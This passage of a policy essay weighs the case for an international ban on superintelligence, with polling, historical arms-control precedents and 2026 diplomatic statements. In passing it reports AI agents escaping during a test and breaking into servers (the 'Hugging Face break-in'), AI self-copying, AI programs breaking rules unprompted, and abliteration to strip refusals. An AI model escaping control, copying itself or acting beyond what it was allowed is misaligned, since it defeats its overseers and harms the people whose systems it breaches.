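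Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, where AGI could arrive in any round and end the game. Countries can then deter each other from racing by threatening to race in later rounds, but the threat is weak if AGI will probably arrive before then. This supports the argument in Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning.

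### Voluntary limits and small first steps

AI companies largely set and judge their own safety limits. This is a strong argument for binding rules, but a national law could solve the problem. The argument supports a treaty only when combined with the fear that companies in other countries will race ahead.

Supporters also argue that governments can agree more easily on a few things to forbid than on everything else about AI. Governments that disagree about privacy or free speech may still agree that nobody should use AI to make a biological weapon. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that such an agreement could prepare the way for common standards, incident reporting and emergency planning.

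Governments find it harder to agree on a prohibition once they have to define what it covers. The campaigners themselves ask whether an AI system is seeking power if it acquires more computing resources to carry out a harmless task. They suggest agreeing first on what is clearly acceptable and what clearly isn't, then using case studies to reduce the number of unclear cases. An AI system copying itself without permission is easier to define, because it is an identifiable action.

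They also want developers to prove in advance that their systems won't cross a red line, and admit that developers of today's language models "probably" can't. A short, modest-looking list of bans could therefore take most chatbots off the market if governments enforced it strictly. If governments accepted weaker evidence, the rule would allow some risk and work more like ordinary regulation.

### Cheating and false assurance

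James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that he pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is a convincing objection to an American ban that China doesn't share, but it applies to a treaty with China only if China would cheat without being caught.

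A treaty with weak penalties could be worse for an honest state than no treaty. Suppose in the first example that inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a secret project, but the penalty is only 1. A state that cheats can expect 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, more than the 3 it gets by complying. The honest state gets 0, whereas it would have got 1 by racing. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

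Governments can reduce the danger of cheating by agreeing on inspections first and limits later, since a country gains less by cheating on an agreement that doesn't require anyone to stop work. The objection that countries will cheat is therefore strongest against a ban that relies on promises or covers projects too small for inspectors to find.

### Is the danger clear enough to justify a ban?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will affect society much as earlier technologies did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. According to a summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, they find the concept of superintelligence incoherent because people's power comes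 from their tools, not from raw intelligence. If they are right, a treaty against superintelligence would restrict real products to prevent something that has no coherent definition.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve. MIRI's researchers think uncertainty is a reason for tighter restrictions.

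That reply makes sense if the worst outcome is extinction, but it can justify almost any restriction for as long as anyone remains unsure.

To justify a treaty now, supporters must also show that superintelligence would be catastrophic, that a treaty is the best way to prevent it, and that the treaty can't wait. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a global ban. The book argues for the last two claims far less fully than for the first. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by arguing that waiting will spread AI chips more widely and allow governments to build secret facilities, both of which would make a later ban harder to verify.

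Some researchers who take the danger seriously don't think a permanent ban would work. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

### Concentrated power and war

Somebody has to enforce a ban, and MIRI's researchers concede that an authoritarian government could misuse their system for monitoring chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence, with little public oversight.

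A few people could rule the world through a superintelligence only if they could control it, and MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could. Their answer is therefore more persuasive to readers who are optimistic about controlling a superintelligence but worried about who would control it. Everyone else has to weigh some risk of oppression against some risk of extinction.

The draft's last resort, an attack on the offending facility, might work against a small state, but against a state with nuclear weapons the threat would be hard to believe or extremely dangerous to carry out. Katzke and Futerman argue that an unrestricted race could also lead to war, since a country might attack a rival that was about to win. The objection is therefore a reason to rely on inspections, sanctions and export controls for as long as possible, and to be very cautious about promising force.

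### Resilience, liability and bans on uses

Some critics would rather prepare society for harm from AI than try to keep dangerous AI from being built. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes efforts to stop the spread of AI as brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. If one company or country gets past it, no other defence remains. Resilience means having several defences, so that each still helps if the others fail. Against an engineered virus, for example, a country could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor sewage for new diseases and stockpile masks.

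*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar for national security. It argues that the US should prepare to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however development unfolds, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

MIRI's researchers support resilience measures but doubt that they are enough. Some weapons are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, there may be a period when AI can attack computer systems that nobody has yet secured. Resilience would be worth having with or without a treaty, and it doesn't require an agreement with China, but it can't replace a treaty to prevent a disaster that leaves no chance to recover.

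Liability has the same limit. The red-lines campaigners point out that penalties can't deter an irreversible loss of control, because no court would be able to collect them.

One can also support bans on uses but oppose bans on development, which is roughly the position of EU law. The same model can write code for a cancer researcher and messages for a stalker, so banning only the harmful use keeps the benefits. This works well for social scoring or sexual images, but less well when AI does something nobody asked for, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

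A final worry is that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already harming. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but they worry much more about people using AI to harm others. The two issues could compete for legislators' limited time, but they don't have to. In 2026 the EU acted on both sexual images and the most capable models.

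### What surveys show

Public support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online in June 2026. It asked them to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

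The ban would have applied to AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Support for it fell from 63% to 21% once voters could choose standards instead. The survey's wording may have favored the standards, because it described them as preventing AI from escaping human control or being used to make biological weapons. Voters who believed that would have had little reason to want a ban.

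In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is close to the proposal in the Statement on Superintelligence, so a conditional ban can be popular or unpopular depending on whether the survey question describes it as a ban. Agreement may also be somewhat inflated, because people tend to say yes to a reasonable-sounding statement when they don't have to give anything up.

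Other American polls show the same pattern. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, writes that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want AI to stay under human control.

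In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), almost three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe, so many people must have supported both. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, only 30% of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

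Most of these questions concern American companies or American law, so the answers are weak evidence of whether voters would accept foreign inspectors. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported international coordination and 26% opposed it, a much smaller majority than for domestic rules. Support for a treaty is clearest for an international ban on one use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, reports that majorities in both parties favoured such a ban. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) questionnaire gave people background first, for instance that some AI programs had broken regulations without being told to. Respondents' answers were therefore better informed than most, but they may not match the views of people who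 haven't read a briefing.

The evidence on expert opinion mostly covers how dangerous experts think AI is, not whether they favor a binding treaty. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom 38% to 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher who gives that answer might still prefer licensing, resilience or a short pause to a treaty. Signatures on calls for a ban don't settle how widely experts support one, because they show how many signed but not how many declined.

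## What do earlier international bans show?

Supporters of AI red lines often point out that governments have banned dangerous things before. Some of those bans worked very well, while others had members that cheated for years. Five of them are worth comparing with AI:

| Treaty | In force since | How members check compliance | Main states outside | Worst known cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Inspectors account for nuclear material | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea says it has left | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
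| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | No inspections | Israel | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | National reports and measurements of the air | None | Illegal production in China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Inspections of stockpiles and factories | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Syrian attacks after joining |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1998 | No inspections | About 80 states, including Iran and North Korea | None on a large scale |

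### Germs and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to put in a missile. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, partly because it had nuclear weapons and considered germs unreliable in battle.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and other members of the convention had no right to inspect the plant. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

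Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the US rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. AI companies could make the same objection to inspectors who want to see their training code.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans chemicals according to their purpose, but it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three groups, and factories that handle more than set amounts must declare this and admit inspectors. A plant can therefore keep making a chemical used in both ink and mustard gas. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the US destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

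Syria shows the limits of these inspections. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors oversaw the removal of what Syria declared, but Syria hadn't declared everything. In April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again, in Khan Shaykhun, and killed more than 80 people. Inspectors later identified the Syrian air force as responsible for several attacks, but Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria. Members may also demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, but none has done so.

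### An unequal bargain on nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the US, Russia, the UK, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire them, and they accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Only four countries have built their first nuclear weapon since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect: India, Pakistan, North Korea, and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. Of the four, only North Korea had joined the treaty before building one.

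The treaty does not account for all of this apparent success. American protection gave allies less reason to build their own bombs, and the US also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear programmes. States with no interest in the bomb were also the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this tendency in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

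Iraq exposed a weakness in nuclear inspections. Until the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited its declared sites while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, just over two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, gases found in refrigerators and spray cans. Members later agreed to phase the gases out, and have now eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls.

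The terms of the Montreal Protocol made joining attractive. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for new equipment. Companies could also sell substitutes, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected to profit from them.

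Members can also update the treaty as the science changes. A two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new schedule binds every member without new ratification.

Some producers still broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the government then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect the violation from the gas in the air before inspectors found the factories, but secretly training an AI model leaves no such trace.

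### A weapon banned before armies used it

In October 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. China had begun to offer one for export, and the US was developing others, but no army had used such weapons widely. The ban does not provide for inspections, yet armies have not made blinding lasers a normal weapon.

Governments also gave up little when they banned blinding laser weapons. Armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind people by accident. Many soldiers found the banned weapons repellent, and few generals considered them essential. The case shows that governments can act before a weapon spreads, but not that they would give up one they badly want.

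### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest precedent for AI is a set of unfinished talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. States have held these talks since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which they also added the ban on blinding lasers. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) reported that most states wanted new binding rules, while some thought the existing laws of war were enough.

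In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Computer Weekly quotes their argument that "clear international red lines will benefit all States". The UN General Assembly has backed action by large majorities, though its resolutions aren't binding. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that 152 states voted for the first resolution, in December 2023, and that the vote a year later was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts support in the latest vote at 163 states.

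A group of government experts drafted possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month the experts agreed on a text that defines the weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the experts' report as heavily watered down.

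The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Russia stopped them from adopting an agenda on the first day, in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, so they had to meet informally all week. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

On the last night, they tried to save the plan by weakening it. According to Løvold, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

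Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The talks therefore missed the 2026 target, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The US preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia in particular, which fits the account of the final night.

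The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's judgement seems fairer, because the experts have been working since 2023 on elements of "an instrument" whose status is undecided.

It is also getting late to repeat the success of the ban on blinding lasers. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. People still fly many of those drones, but an enemy can jam the pilot's radio link, which gives armies a strong reason to let the drone choose its own target.

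Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Deen that the keenest states are increasingly prepared to do so. States took this route to ban cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. Norway started separate talks in 2007, and states adopted a ban the next year, but the US, Russia and China never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster bombs since 2022, and the US supplied some of Ukraine's. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025. A treaty among willing states can be quick and strict, but it doesn't bind the countries that matter most for frontier AI.

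### What the successful bans share

Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Treaties on trade and finance usually worked, but those on human rights, the environment and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve results. These findings are a reason not to rely on promises, but an average over hundreds of treaties is weak evidence about any particular one. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is an environmental treaty that uses trade measures.

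High compliance can also be misleading. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply because a treaty asks for little more than they would have done anyway. The ban on blinding lasers may be an example, but the Montreal Protocol isn't, since it closed down an industry.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth conclude from many historical cases that a ban has to be both desirable and feasible to work. States are more likely to give up a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value. A ban is also easier to achieve if it is clear what is banned, states can check each other's compliance, and only a few countries have to agree.

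The five cases mostly fit this account. Inspections matter less than one might expect, since the laser ban has held without them and Syria broke a treaty that had them. They matter most when a state could gain a lot by cheating, but even then somebody must be willing to punish violations.

### How AI compares

| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Moderate, with substitutes | None for bombs, high for reactors | Very high |
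| Dual use | Little military use | Power stations need much less enriched uranium than bombs | The same model can fix software or attack it |
| Visibility | Detectable in the air | Special plants and radioactive traces | Large data centres are visible; copies of a model are not |
| Number of actors | A few large producers | A few dozen states with the means | A few leading developers, many users of open models |
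| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Very fast |

Of the factors that make a technology hard to ban, dual use is the most serious for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, compares technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is everywhere, as is largely true of AI, because inspectors then need to see so much that they learn a rival's other secrets.

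The comparison with earlier bans looks more favorable for some red lines than for others. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons resembles the ban on blinding laser weapons, because governments would give up something few of them want. Companies could obey a ban on helping people make biological weapons and still sell nearly everything they sell now, much as DuPont went on selling refrigerants after the ban on CFCs. Superintelligence has no such substitute. Narrow medical AI might supply some of the benefits, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that hopes for a decisive military advantage.

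An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's method for tightening limits quickly, by letting a qualified majority lower a compute threshold for all parties without waiting for each parliament to approve. However, the US and China might refuse to be outvoted, and the Montreal Protocol did not require them to accept that on a matter of national security.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need an agency like the IAEA. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for the think tank Chatham House, that nuclear safeguards depend on physical materials that inspectors can measure and track, and that AI has no real equivalent.

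The obvious answer is that AI chips could play the part of uranium, since they are expensive and few companies can make them. But the amount of material in a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA can go on treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one. If that amount fell threefold a year, like the computing needed for a given level of AI in MIRI's estimate, five years later a bomb would need only:

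8 kg ÷ 3^5 ≈ 33 grams

A thief can also copy a trained model without taking the original, which nobody can do with plutonium. The analogy therefore works better for controlling the training of the next very large model than for controlling models that already exist.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz raises a more basic objection, that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the combustion engine, which changed nearly everything armies did. States never negotiated a treaty against engines. The objection is persuasive for AI in general, but less so for a red line around one dangerous capability, since states were able to ban nerve gas even though they could never have banned chemistry.

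Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about borrowing from nuclear inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty need not be harder than the checks nuclear inspectors have already managed. But Baker stresses that the preparation has to start early.

The closest nuclear precedent for a ban on superintelligence is probably a US plan that failed. In June 1946, when only the US had the bomb, it proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The US would give up its bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, suspected that the plan would preserve an American monopoly, and tested its own bomb in 1949. A treaty that stopped AI development today would raise the same suspicion in whichever country was behind.

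## How close are governments to an agreement?

Governments are fairly close to agreeing that they should warn each other of serious AI accidents and compare how they test models. They are much further from agreeing on any international ban. The one general treaty on AI is not yet in force, and the statements that leaders signed in the autumn of 2026 are not binding.

| Document | Date | Legal force | United States | China |
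|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | None | Signed | Not signed |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| G7 leaders' statement | June 2026 | None | Joined | Not a member |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | None | Not signed | Not signed |
| Paris declaration | November 2026 | None | Attended, did not sign | Not signed |
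| US–China understandings | September to November 2026 | None known | Agreed | Agreed, according to US officials |

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

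States that join must apply principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability to AI that public authorities use or that companies use on their behalf. They must also manage the risks and give people a way to complain. For example, if a Norwegian city council rejected a job applicant with the help of a ranking program, Norway would have to make sure the applicant could learn enough about the program to challenge the decision.

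For other private companies, each state can either apply the same principles, as Norway chose to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so the convention should change little for a software firm in Spain.

Article 16 of the convention requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the convention contains no list of bans. A government could consider social scoring, decide that no ban was necessary, and still comply.

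The convention's exemptions are broad. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This makes the research exemption narrower than the AI Act's. A test in which an AI agent escapes and breaks into servers holding personal data might well lose the exemption.

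The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. The states include Canada, Japan, the UK and the US, which signed under President Biden. As of 23 October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. The convention takes effect just over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

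Once it is in force, its members will report to each other at regular conferences. It has no inspectors or fines.

### Thresholds, panels and summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers committed to identifying risk thresholds. Sixteen AI companies each promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. These promises resemble red lines, except that each company sets its own. Governments planned to discuss common thresholds at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but did not agree on any there.

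In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to gather evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can make rules.

The panel may still matter because a single government that thinks the danger is small can start a race, and a shared assessment of the evidence makes that less likely. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the panel warned on 21 September 2026 that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in.

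When the G7 leaders met in Evian in June, much of the discussion was about access to AI. Trump had just told Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models, and the other leaders wanted a way around the restriction. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" (countries or companies) use advanced American models for cyber defence. In their joint statement, they promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

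Access gives the US some influence over its allies. A government that hopes to become a trusted partner may be slow to propose rules that the US president dislikes.

### The September call

Norway and Finland led the most ambitious joint statement so far, published on 21 September as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which makes three requests:

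- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

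Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. (Some reports count 21 or 22 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

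The call doesn't prohibit anything. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing, although only a government can make testing mandatory. In the EU, providers of the most capable models already have to evaluate them, so the Commission was asking for something its own law requires, while Kenya and Australia were asking for something new. Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents escaped during a test.

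The third request could bring governments closer to agreeing on a red line. They would have to agree on a capability threshold before they could call a meeting about it, and that is a large part of defining a red line. But the institution would only bring states together, so unless they gave it more power, the company could keep training its model during the talks.

AI companies supported some of this. Aguirre reports that two days later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the UN Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Companies have good reasons to prefer one testing standard to several, so their statements are better evidence that they would accept shared tests than that they would accept a limit on what they build.

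### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a longer text, which companies also signed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK had not signed the September call, so 24 countries have now signed at least one of the two texts.

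Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts only six countries but ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI. Neither count includes Google, Meta or the Chinese government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US did not sign.

The signatories promise to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and build a public collection of testing methods. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential ways to report systemic risks. They also accept that the law should specify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

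The companies' most concrete promise is to have ways of shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This is useful because it is unclear how far the AI Act applies to models used only internally. However, each company would still decide when to shut a model down.

Elsewhere the wording is weaker. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration (editing an open model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests). The signatories see value in strengthening their existing incident-reporting arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with what they already do.

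CeSIA, the French safety group that helped to launch the Global Call, says the declaration is weak. The text supports this criticism, since it sets no common limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty. If OpenAI and Anthropic each built a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, one company could shut its model down and the other could release its model with a few filters, and both could say they had kept their word. The declaration also commits companies to follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect in a country without such standards.

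### Canada's board and the EU's second attempt

Canada wants a permanent organisation, which it calls the Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was already discussing an AI safety organisation with other G7 governments in September (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said that governments need to set up a global board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Prime Minister Mark Carney supports the idea, as do the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November about enforcing the AI Act.

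The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis to recommend standards for banks and other financial firms. It can't force anyone to adopt them and relies on its members to put them into national law. If Canada's board worked the same way, it might recommend which models need outside testing, and each country would then decide whether to require it. The US and China both belong to the financial board, and a technology board without them could do little about the most important companies.

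The EU has also renewed its efforts. In November the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and EU officials hope a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, von der Leyen called Congress a possible partner for talks on global rules but expected progress to be slow. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement.

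The US midterms will probably help the chances of an agreement less than EU officials hope. The president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, so a Democratic majority could neither start nor approve one alone. Trump can also veto domestic AI laws. Congress could still hold hearings, attach conditions to spending and show other governments what a later administration might accept.

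### The American and Chinese positions

The US government opposes global rules but is willing to make limited arrangements with China. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The same week, the White House announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

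The two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which makes later announcements easy to misread. When American officials talk about a dialogue with China on superintelligence, they mean AI in general. They are not discussing a ban on AI that outperforms humans at everything.

Bessent set out the American position in a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US expects to keep competing with China while using the talks to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump had agreed to the alerts in September but was reluctant to add other guardrails because he wanted to preserve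 the American lead.

Chinese officials have been positive but less specific. In May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China and the US should cooperate on developing and governing AI, and that their leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments (The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). The commerce ministry confirmed in September that the first dialogue had taken place as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Separately, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

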